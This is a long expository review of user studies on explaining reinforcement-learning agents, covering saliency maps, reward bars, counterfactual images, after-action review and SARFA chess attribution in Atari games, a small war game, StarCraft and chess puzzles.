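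The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. The agents had learned to place their paddle based on the opponent's position. Scores for single features are least reliable when features move together like this, but in this case the map did highlight the opponent's paddle. Viewers had no reason to find that worrying, because a good player might also watch the opponent. The hint pixels, by contrast, were easy to recognise as a wrong input because they didn't belong in the game.

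Delfosse and colleagues found the problem differently. They had built an agent that lists the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then chooses its move with a decision tree. Reading the tree, they saw that in one position the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and depended little on the ball. They then knew what to test in ordinary agents. They could also fix the problem in their own agent by removing the opponent from its list of inputs. The retrained agent played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

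*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents also do worse when every object stays on the screen and the only change is that the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents' unfamiliarity with an invisible paddle may therefore not fully explain the collapse.

Agents have similar problems in games other than Pong. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 modified versions of 16 Atari games, and Blüml and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 versions of over 33 games. Many of the changes make a game easier, for example by stopping the traffic that the player has to cross. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a modified version of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The deep-learning agent that coped best with the changes lost more than half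 its performance in 10 of the 15. This strongly suggests that many agents depend on details that a person would ignore. However, a fall in score doesn't identify the detail, and some agents may fail because the screen looks new. Blüml and colleagues argue that importance maps can locate the decisive areas of the screen, but that only changing the game reveals the shortcut.

### Testing the maps by intervention

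One way to check a saliency map is to keep only the parts it highlights and see whether the agent still makes the same move. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested several methods this way in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. With the blurring method, the agent kept its move 92.7% of the time in a driving simulator, 44.6% in the submarine game Seaquest, and only 16.9% in Super Mario Bros. With their own method, it did so more than 95% of the time in all three. The comparison favours their method because they trained it to preserve the agent's move, which the blurring method isn't designed to do. Still, a viewer who assumed that the areas highlighted by the blurring method in Super Mario Bros. were all the agent needed would usually be wrong.

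Zuo and colleagues also showed their maps to 63 people, and more than 89% found them helpful for understanding the agents. This result measures opinion, since these participants, unlike the Oregon students, did not have to work out anything about an agent that could be marked right or wrong.

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows exactly how a trained network decides. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program whose every step researchers can inspect and score. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet a standard method that measures the effect of tiny changes assigned the joystick no influence on the picture. The method fails here because the cannon jumps between whole columns of pixels, so a tiny change in the input does not move it. The team has not yet applied the test to learned agents.

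The best recent evidence in favour of saliency comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up each object's saliency over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames, and compared ten agents from each of four training algorithms. All four kinds of agent learned to play Breakout, but the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the agents with high brick saliency lost nearly all their reward, while the others played as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the surrounding wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

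The maps predicted which agents would fail and which change would make them fail, and neither showed in the agents' ordinary scores. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing saliency, including the blurring method. Beylier and colleagues still hold that saliency alone cannot establish that an agent uses a feature, so they paired it with tests of behaviour.

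They ran another such test in a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned points only from the first ball, but their saliency maps showed that the second ball still had some influence. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, these agents mostly went for the first but sometimes chased the second. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

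## Ms. Pac-Man: can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze full of dots while four ghosts chase it. Touching a ghost costs a life. Eating one of the maze's four large power pills turns the ghosts blue for a while and lets the player eat them. A dot is worth 10 points, a power pill 50, and the blue ghosts 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 in succession.

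Players can pursue several different goals in Ms. Pac-Man, and researchers can influence which one an agent learns by changing what earns a reward. If they reward an agent only for eating power pills, they have a good idea of its goal and can mark people's answers about it right or wrong. This is an advantage over the Breakout experiments, where nobody knew for certain whether an agent was aiming at tunnels.

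### Predicting the next move

An early study asked people for something simpler than a goal. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made saliency maps out of whole objects instead of patches of pixels. They painted over one object at a time, such as a ghost or a pill, and recorded the change in the Q-value of the agent's chosen action:

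w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w means the agent predicts more reward with the object there, and a negative w means it predicts less. Squaring the scores in the Breakout study removed this sign, but the map here keeps it by showing helpful and harmful objects in different shades.

Forty people in Pittsburgh first watched a five-second clip twice and then judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from that clip or from another one, in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People could therefore recognise some information in the maps, although matching a map to a scene doesn't require any idea of why the agent moved.

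The same people then predicted the agent's next move in clips that stopped just before an important turn. After each clip, half the group saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as saliency maps. Accuracy was about the same, at 58.0% with the maps and 56.5% with the screenshots. Without the screenshots, people who saw the maps could not easily tell what each shape was, so the maps may still have given them some useful information. The experiment doesn't show whether the maps help someone who can also see the screen, which is how most people would use them.

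In one of the ten test positions, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some dots. The agent went down. With screenshots, 75% of people predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. With maps, 60% predicted down. The screenshot group had apparently predicted what a person would do, so a map might help when the agent plays differently from a person. People also predicted better with maps in one other position, but they did better with screenshots in a third, and Iyer and colleagues had no way to tell in advance which positions would favour which.

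### Which moments to show

People can learn little about an agent's goal from one turn, so later studies showed them several moments from each agent's play. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether the choice of moments matters and whether adding saliency maps helps. They trained one agent on roughly the ordinary score, one on power pills alone, and one on the ordinary score with an extra penalty for being eaten.

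The 133 participants, whom the team recruited online, each saw five short clips of every agent. Two groups saw clips from random points in the agent's play. The other two saw a strategy summary from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm that avoids near-duplicates. It looks for situations in which the choice of action matters a lot:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

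A moment is a candidate for the summary if the best move is worth much more than the second-best, such as 20 versus 5. If they are worth 20 and 19, choosing the second-best makes little difference, so the moment is dull. The original algorithm instead subtracted the lowest Q-value from the highest. That worked badly here because several joystick directions do the same thing, and an agent that never uses some of them doesn't learn sensible values for them.

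One random-clip group and one summary group also saw green highlights from a saliency method that traces the agent's output back through the network. All participants then selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also described each strategy in writing and, for each pair of agents, chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

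| What people saw | Score for picking objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| Summary | 2.5 | 70% |
| Summary with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people better moments instead of random clips raised their object score by one point without saliency maps (p = .008) and by almost two with them (p = .00003). Adding saliency maps to the summaries with better moments made almost no difference. With random clips, people who saw the maps scored half as high as those who didn't, but the team had tested only for an improvement, so it's unclear whether the drop was due to chance. The maps may have helped people with random clips choose the better agent, since accuracy rose from 54% to 65% (p = .062).

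Saliency maps had their best result in this study on the written descriptions. Among people who saw summaries, the average description score was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = .088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agents relied on the area right around Pac-Man. As with the hint pixels in Breakout, the maps seem to have helped people see which input an agent used, but the summaries were better at showing the agents' goals.

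Many participants seem to have ignored the maps, as fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned the highlights. Others may have misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought that an agent with highlights all over the maze was good because it took more into account, although it had not yet learned what was important. The 19 participants with training in AI seemed to choose agents better with the maps, but each group had only four or five such people, so this is weak evidence.

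### Reward bars and altered screens

Reward decomposition shows how much reward an agent expects from each source, so the viewer has less to infer. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained three agents that favoured normal pills (the dots), power pills or blue ghosts. Some of the 159 participants watched either random clips or summaries of the agents' play. The rest saw still images with bars showing the expected rewards. For each pair of rewards, participants said which the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

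People who saw the bars did clearly better than people who saw either kind of clip without them (p < .001). Summaries also worked better than random clips (p = .002), but summaries with bars were no better overall than random clips with bars. People had the most trouble with the agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. This preference was recognised by 31% of people with both summaries and bars and 12% of those with random clips, while guessing among the three possible answers would have produced 33%.

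The test suited the bars unusually well. The rewards alone didn't determine what each agent preferred. The agent trained on the plain rewards favored normal pills most, although each was worth the least, because the maze has so many of them. The team therefore worked out the right answers by studying the agents' Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars display those same Q-values, so people could read much of the answer from the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have been too well suited to the task. The method also requires an agent whose designers separated the rewards before training it.

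Counterfactual images can be made for an existing agent. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to redraw a screen with as few changes as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill but takes it when a ghost is removed from the picture, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

Participants saw five screens for each of three agents, and could move a slider between the original and the altered version. They scored a point for an agent if they picked its main target and no other object besides Pac-Man. Out of three points, participants averaged 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with images from an older method, and 1.65 with the new images. This is a large gain, especially since the new images led the Pac-Man agents to take the intended action only 46–59% of the time. Exclusions may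 explain part of the gain. The team kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of 30 in the group with the new images. One reason for excluding people was that they hadn't looked at any counterfactuals, which couldn't apply to the control group.

The counterfactuals improved people's understanding but didn't help them choose an agent for a job. People had to say which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. This also required understanding the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for an average of 6,490 steps but scored only 944 points, while the one that hunted blue ghosts scored 2,036 points in 708 steps. Many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

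*GANterfactual-RL* compares these results with the earlier ones, reporting 37% of the maximum understanding score for saliency, 60% for reward decomposition and 50% for its own images (although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%). These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies differed in their agents, participants and scoring. Participants lost points for wrong objects in the saliency study and earned a point only for an exact answer in the counterfactual study. In the reward study, they answered questions about pairs, where a guess is right a third of the time.

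The 37% can't really be credited to saliency either, because people who saw the same summaries without saliency maps scored almost the same. It's safer to compare each explanation with the control group in its own study. By that measure, saliency didn't help people pick out the important objects, the new counterfactuals doubled the score, and reward bars helped a lot on a task close to what they display.

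### Four goals and four explanations

Towers and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing four explanations on the same 100 people with the same agents. Each agent had a different source of reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for every dot.
- **Eat power pills and ghosts:** +1 for every power pill and every blue ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

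For each question, people saw a screen from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, then chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per kind.

Two of the explanations covered the future. One was a clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The other showed the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, in a chart and a written summary. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), the doctoral thesis behind the study, describes using a language model to write these summaries for people who would struggle with the chart. The other two covered only the next action. One named it in a sentence, and the other was a saliency map of what influenced it most.

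| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% of answers right on average. With saliency maps, five of the 100 people got at least three of their four questions right, as expected from guessing. With training clips, 44 did.

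The clips worked best for the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%). When the agent was trying to eat dots, people chose pills and ghosts about as often as the right answer. This is an easy mistake because an agent has to eat dots on its way to a power pill.

With the reward forecasts, people did well on only one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to die, and close to chance on the rest. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to notice a minus sign. The forecasts also contained clues to the other goals. According to Towers, the dot-eating agent earns a reward every two or three steps, the pill-and-ghost agent every 20 to 30, and the surviving agent at every step. But to use these clues, a person has to know how often each agent earns a reward and connect that to the pattern in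 the chart.

The sentence naming the next action also seemed to work for one goal, survival, which people identified correctly 46.5% of the time. Much of this was probably because people given this explanation chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers, whatever the agent was doing, which made them more likely to be right when survival was the goal.

For every goal, the saliency maps led more people to one particular wrong answer than to the right one. People most often took the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent, mistook the pill-and-ghost agent and the survivor for each other, and thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which features matter for a given goal. This could happen because an agent that runs from ghosts and one that runs into them both need to track where the ghosts are, so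 a bright ghost on the map fits either one.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, though, because if people had guessed at random, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four goals about one time in three. The clearest case is the agent trying to die, where 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and no other answer got more than 25.

The study also had no group that saw the screen without an explanation and no group that saw ordinary clips of the agent playing, so its only baseline is chance. Participants may have done best with the training clips only because the clips let them watch the agent for longer. If so, someone who wants to find out an agent's goal should watch it play before turning to a saliency map. Some participants also reported that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks.

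### Confidence and accuracy

People were often confident even when the explanations had barely helped them. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. When a sentence named the next action, the 48 answers people gave with the most confidence were right 20.8% of the time, less often than their less confident answers. Confidence clearly tracked accuracy only with training clips, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones, leaving out five answers at the lowest confidence level.

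The ratings at the end of each part were no better a guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the next-action sentence about as well as the training clips (3.50 against 3.56), but the clips led to almost twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last for felt understanding, so a designer who picked explanations by these ratings would have put the next-action sentence well ahead of it.

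Other studies of this game found similar mismatches. People did much better on the test with Septon and colleagues' reward bars than with video summaries, but were about equally satisfied with both. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw the new counterfactual images understood the agents better than people who saw no counterfactuals, but were no more satisfied. Some complained about smudges in the images.

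The gap also appears outside games. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. But explanations don't always inflate confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), confidence was almost identical across three groups, including one that got no explanation, and people were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct.

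Researchers still use such ratings as evidence that explanations work. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings between 4.38 and 4.63 for how understandable, satisfying and sufficient its explanations were, and concludes that participants found them "highly effective". But the Ms. Pac-Man results show that people can think well of an explanation and still be unable to use it.

### Is a goal too much to ask of one decision?

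A defender of saliency maps could object that the goal test is unfair, because a saliency map explains one decision, and one decision may not reveal a goal. If there are dots on the left and a ghost on the right, an agent that eats dots and an agent that tries to survive will probably both go left. Gyevnar and Towers themselves argue that different explanations suit different audiences and purposes.

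Huber and colleagues also point out that an agent may not look at the objects it is after the way a person would. Their own agents relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man. Even an accurate map of what such an agent relies on might not show its goal.

The 22.5% result shows that saliency maps are a poor tool for working out what an agent is trying to do, though it doesn't prove that they are useless. The task is realistic, because a developer whose agent behaves strangely needs to know what it is pursuing. People also think about goals without being prompted. When participants in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) talked about an agent learning to cross a grid, 23 of their 264 statements were about what it was trying to do, though more were about how it chose its moves.

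Saliency maps have not done much better on easier tests. Iyer and colleagues asked people only about the agent's next move, which is what a saliency map is meant to explain, and the maps helped no more than screenshots did. Huber and colleagues showed people five clips of each agent instead of one decision, and the maps still didn't help them pick out the important objects. The reward bars also explain single decisions, but they did reveal the agents' priorities. The main difference is that the bars show directly what the agent expects to gain, while people have to infer it from a map's highlights.

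The objection also doesn't explain the overconfidence. If a map doesn't contain the answer, a person who understands the map should realise this and say they are unsure, but people said they were unsure for only 97 of their 400 answers.

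## A small war game: saliency maps against reward bars

The Ms. Pac-Man studies tested saliency maps and reward bars on different people with different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. An earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested both in one experiment. All 124 participants saw the same agent make the same 14 decisions. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got reward bars, and one got both.

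The team wanted a strategy game, but StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching a match tend to notice different things, so they built a much smaller war game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with an object in each of its four quadrants. The objects are big and small forts, towns, cities and other tanks. Each is either a friend or an enemy, and the agent must attack one of them. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when its friends or its own tank do. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damaging an enemy fort and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the game ends when the tank dies. A big, healthy fort is worth a lot of points but also does a lot of damage to the tank.

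The participants came from Oregon State University. None was a computer science major or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. At each decision, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote why. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could help only if people learned something from it that applied to later decisions. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent worked.

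### Splitting a Q-value into six parts

To produce reward bars, an agent has to keep a separate estimate for each source of reward. This agent had six:

- damage to enemy forts
- destruction of enemy forts
- damage to friendly forts
- destruction of friendly forts
- damage to towns and cities
- destruction of towns and cities

The Q-value is the sum of the six estimates:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

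Here c is the type of reward. In a longer account of the same experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule that adjusts each estimate after every move in training:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the agent's next action. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the agent's estimate for destroying enemy forts is 50. It destroys one, receives 100, and expects 60 more of this type of reward from its next action. Together these give 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 154, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 154, which makes it 60.4.

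The six estimates add up to an ordinary Q-value because they all use the same next action. If each were based on the best next action for its own type of reward, the total would describe an agent that could attack several objects at once.

The reward bars chart these estimates, with six bars for each of the four possible attacks. The agent picks the attack whose bars have the highest sum, so the chart shows the numbers that determine its choice, but some of this agent's estimates were badly off.

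### Saliency maps made by altering objects

The saliency maps used perturbation, as in Breakout, but the team altered whole objects instead of blurring patches of the screen. They turned friends into enemies, big objects into small ones and cities into forts, and the reverse in each case. They also removed tanks, and raised and lowered each object's health by 30%. An object's saliency was the size of the resulting change in one of the estimates:

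saliency = |Q_c(s with the object altered, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

Each kind of alteration had its own map, with brighter colours for larger changes. A viewer could see that a fort's health mattered more than its size, which a single map of bright patches can't show. But like the Breakout maps, these maps don't show the sign of the change, so a bright fort on the health map could mean that the agent prefers healthy forts or that it avoids them.

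The group that saw only saliency maps got one row, for the attack the agent chose, while the group that saw both maps and reward bars got four rows of maps. Any difference between these groups could come from the extra maps, the bars, or both.

### Describing the agent

To score the final descriptions, the researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted some for mistakes.

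| Comparison of description scores | p |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | .005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | .012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | .086 |

People with both explanations did about 23 points better than those with none, according to the published statistics. Reward bars had a clear effect, and saliency maps had a marginal one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than those with none. They report no direct test of both explanations against reward bars alone, so this doesn't establish that having both is better.

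The scoring also favoured the bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had told participants that the bars showed the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 62 people who saw bars, 36 mentioned this idea, compared with 10 of the 62 who didn't. That difference alone would make the average mark about ten points higher with bars, which is probably a large part of their effect.

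People who had played strategy games described the agent better than newcomers did, but only in the groups without reward bars (the correlations were 0.44 with no explanation and 0.31 with saliency maps). The bars may have given newcomers information that experienced players could work out alone, but this is a guess, because only 27 of the 124 participants were newcomers.

### A mistake in the agent's estimates

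The best evidence for reward bars comes from a mistake in the trained agent that the researchers had not planned. The agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. Yet its reward estimates for harming friends were often strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy, as if it would attack its friends later.

The training method caused this. During training, the agent explored the game by making some moves at random, 90% at first and 10% by the end. Some of these moves hit friends. The method's estimates of future reward assumed that the random moves would continue, so they included a risk of harming a friend on every extra turn the agent stayed alive. After training, the random moves stopped but the estimates stayed the same. The researchers called this the agent's "paranoia".

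Eight people noticed the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, this would have happened about one time in 300. One of them wrote the highest-scoring description of all, pointing out that the agent had come to give its own destruction a positive value. Still, 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars missed the problem.

Saliency maps may also have helped people notice that when the tank was close to death, the agent stopped playing as usual and made what amounted to suicide attacks. Of the fifteen people who mentioned this change, ten had seen saliency maps. This evidence is weaker, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

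### Predicting the next target

Better descriptions did not lead to clearly better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, although the decisions varied so much in difficulty that a small improvement would have been hard to see. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation predicted correctly. One of those four had only one enemy on the map, and nearly everyone in every group got it right.

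When the agent acted counter-intuitively, no group did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. In two such cases, the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone who saw only reward bars got the first of these cases wrong. The agent's own health probably mattered there. Some people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars worked this out by combining them, but their group was still right no more than 25% of the time.

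In another case, the agent ignored a weak enemy tank that seemed to threaten its friends and attacked a different enemy. Most participants (77%) predicted wrongly, mostly because they expected the agent to deal with the tank. The agent attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack, which fits the six rewards, since none of them is for tanks. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, the two groups with bars predicted better than the two without, but at two of the three, the groups with bars still did no better than guessing.

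When making predictions, people who saw reward bars tried to imagine the next chart about three times in 14 decisions on average, compared with once for people who saw only saliency maps. The group with bars alone also referred to the current state of the game less often than the others. Reasoning about the agent's estimates took their attention away from the board, and it is unclear whether it improved their predictions.

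Anderson and colleagues argue that different explanations suit different situations, since each of the four groups, including the one with no explanation, was the most accurate at several of the 14 decisions. But some group would come first at each decision even if the explanations had no effect. The researchers also came up with reasons why each explanation had helped or failed only after seeing the results. Those reasons are plausible, and three decisions support the one about tanks, but they would need to be tested in another experiment.

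### The cost of too much information

At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A person with no explanation chose the right target and gave that reason. A person with both explanations considered the tank's health, then which objects were friends, then a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target.

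People had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined. At every decision, the extra time this group took was also greater than the extra time for maps alone and for bars alone added together. This may be partly because the group had four rows of maps to read instead of one.

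People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps did (p = .007).

Despite these drawbacks, the group with both explanations wrote the best descriptions at the end. The extra information seems to have helped people form a general picture over two hours, but interfered with some individual predictions. Anderson and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when people ask for them, which would at least let people skip them for easy decisions. This would not solve the problem in a larger game, since even here four possible attacks produced 24 bars, with five saliency maps available for each. An explanation can be completely accurate and still contain too much information to use, as chess experts found with the early decision trees for endgames.

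### After-action review

The participants in this experiment had to work out for themselves how to study the explanations. Researchers at the same university next tried giving people a procedure. The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training, and Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted it for judging an agent. A facilitator takes the person through seven steps:

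1. Explain the game and how the review will work.
2. Explain what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Ask what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. Play those rounds and ask what happened.
5. Ask why it happened, then show the agent's explanation.
6. Ask what the person would change and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
7. At the end, ask what they have learned overall.

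Steps 3 to 6 are a loop, which the facilitator repeats for each decision under review.

The test game was a version of StarCraft II called Tug of War. It has two lanes, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Players buy buildings that send out new troops every round. Each of the three kinds of troops beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest one loses.

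The agent searches two rounds ahead, and its explanation is a diagram of part of that search. The diagram shows moves the agent considered, the replies and resulting positions it predicted, and its estimated chances of winning. People can check these predictions against the next round of the game, which they can't do with a saliency map.

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure on 11 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Many said it kept their thinking organised. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, added a study of 22 more. Some saw the search diagram and others saw only the agent's values for its possible moves. People with the diagram made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, including nine reports of problems, compared with 20 comments and four reports from the others. People who saw only the values objected to the agent's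 strategy, for example because it had left money unspent. Some people with the diagram also caught specific predictions that turned out to be wrong.

The diagram misled people too. Several of the first 11 students thought it showed a long-term plan, and one was "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy a particular base, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead. Because everyone in both studies used the procedure, neither study could show whether it helped.

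In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran the missing comparison between people who used the procedure and people who didn't. They recruited 65 people with experience of strategy games and no training in AI, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. Everyone saw the same search diagrams, which contained ten faults. For example, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain its health, which the rules don't allow, and that two troops would come out of a building that can produce only one per round. People got half the credit for a fault by marking where it was and half by describing it.

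| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (credit earned, out of the total for all ten faults) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (credit earned, relative to the number of reports) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults that people found (p < .0001). Their precision rose too (p = .046), so they were not just calling everything a problem. Khanna and colleagues also report that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than a ratio of percentages would.

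It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. People who used it had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and for each problem they had to write what was wrong, why, and what they would change. They could also label each problem. They also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of the improvement. A group that spent the same time without the questions would have helped separate these effects.

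All participants had the diagrams, so the experiment tested the procedure rather than the diagrams. Even so, the 8% is discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing people an explanation is enough. The faults were visible in the diagrams, and the researchers had exaggerated nine of the ten because people in early trials could hardly find them. People who used the procedure still missed more than three quarters of the faults. Participants also knew from the start that the agent would lose and that their job was to find out what was wrong with it. People who rely on an agent in ordinary use would not know this.

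## Chess puzzles with the important pieces highlighted

In the experiments so far, people watched an agent and tried to describe it, predict its actions or find its faults. In a chess puzzle, people choose a move themselves and only one is correct, so puzzles directly test whether feature importance improves their decisions. Puri, Verma and colleagues ran this test with 40 chess players in *Explain Your Move* (2019), comparing two existing kinds of saliency map with their own, SARFA. They had wanted to understand the chess program AlphaZero and found that existing maps missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones (*Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, 2020).

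### Removing one piece at a time

In the paper's main example, Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. SARFA scores each piece in five steps:

1. Get the agent's Q-value for every legal move. The move to explain, â, is the one with the highest Q-value.
2. Remove the piece and get the Q-values again, keeping only the moves that are legal in both positions.
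3. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measure how far the share of â falls.
4. Leave out â, and measure how much the shares of the other moves shift among themselves.
5. Combine the two measurements into one score.

For steps 3 to 5, the formulas are

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here s is the original position and s′ is the position without the piece. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ r′ₐ ln(r′ₐ / rₐ), which measures how much the shares of the other moves change when the piece is removed. The sum runs over the other moves, and rₐ and r′ₐ are the shares of move a before and after the removal. If the shares stay the same, D is 0 and K is 1. The more they shift, the closer K gets to 0. The final score S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is high only if both are.

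The following numbers are invented, and White has just three moves:

| | Q of Bb6 | Q of Bb4 | Q of a quiet move | Share of Bb6 | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.88 | | | |
| Without the white knight | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Without a black pawn | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Without the white queen | −1 | −6 | −3 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

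Removing the knight or the pawn lowers Bb6's share by the same amount. But removing the knight makes Bb6 a bad move, while removing the pawn only makes a different move better, so K halves the pawn's score. The queen scores zero because losing it hurts White whatever White plays, which doesn't help explain why Bb6 is better than the alternatives.

The older formulas would make the queen the brightest piece. The method from the Ms. Pac-Man study by Iyer and colleagues, which measures the drop in the chosen move's Q-value, gives the queen 4, the knight 3 and the pawn 0. The squared change in value, from the Breakout study by Greydanus and colleagues, gives them 8, 2 and 0.5.

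One weakness of SARFA is that its scores depend on the unit of reward. Doubling every Q-value in the example would not change the agent's play, but the knight's score would rise to 0.93 and the pawn's would fall to 0.25.

To check the maps against human judgement, Puri and colleagues had three players rated above 2200 mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA agreed well with the majority. Its AUC was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. The harmonic mean of the two measurements matched the experts better than either measurement alone or three other ways of combining them.

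There is some support for removing pieces to find the important ones. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that removing an enemy piece that could be won lowered the strength of an image model's chosen move by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for another enemy piece. Maps of the model's attention, an internal measure of how much it draws on each part of the picture, did not reveal this dependence.

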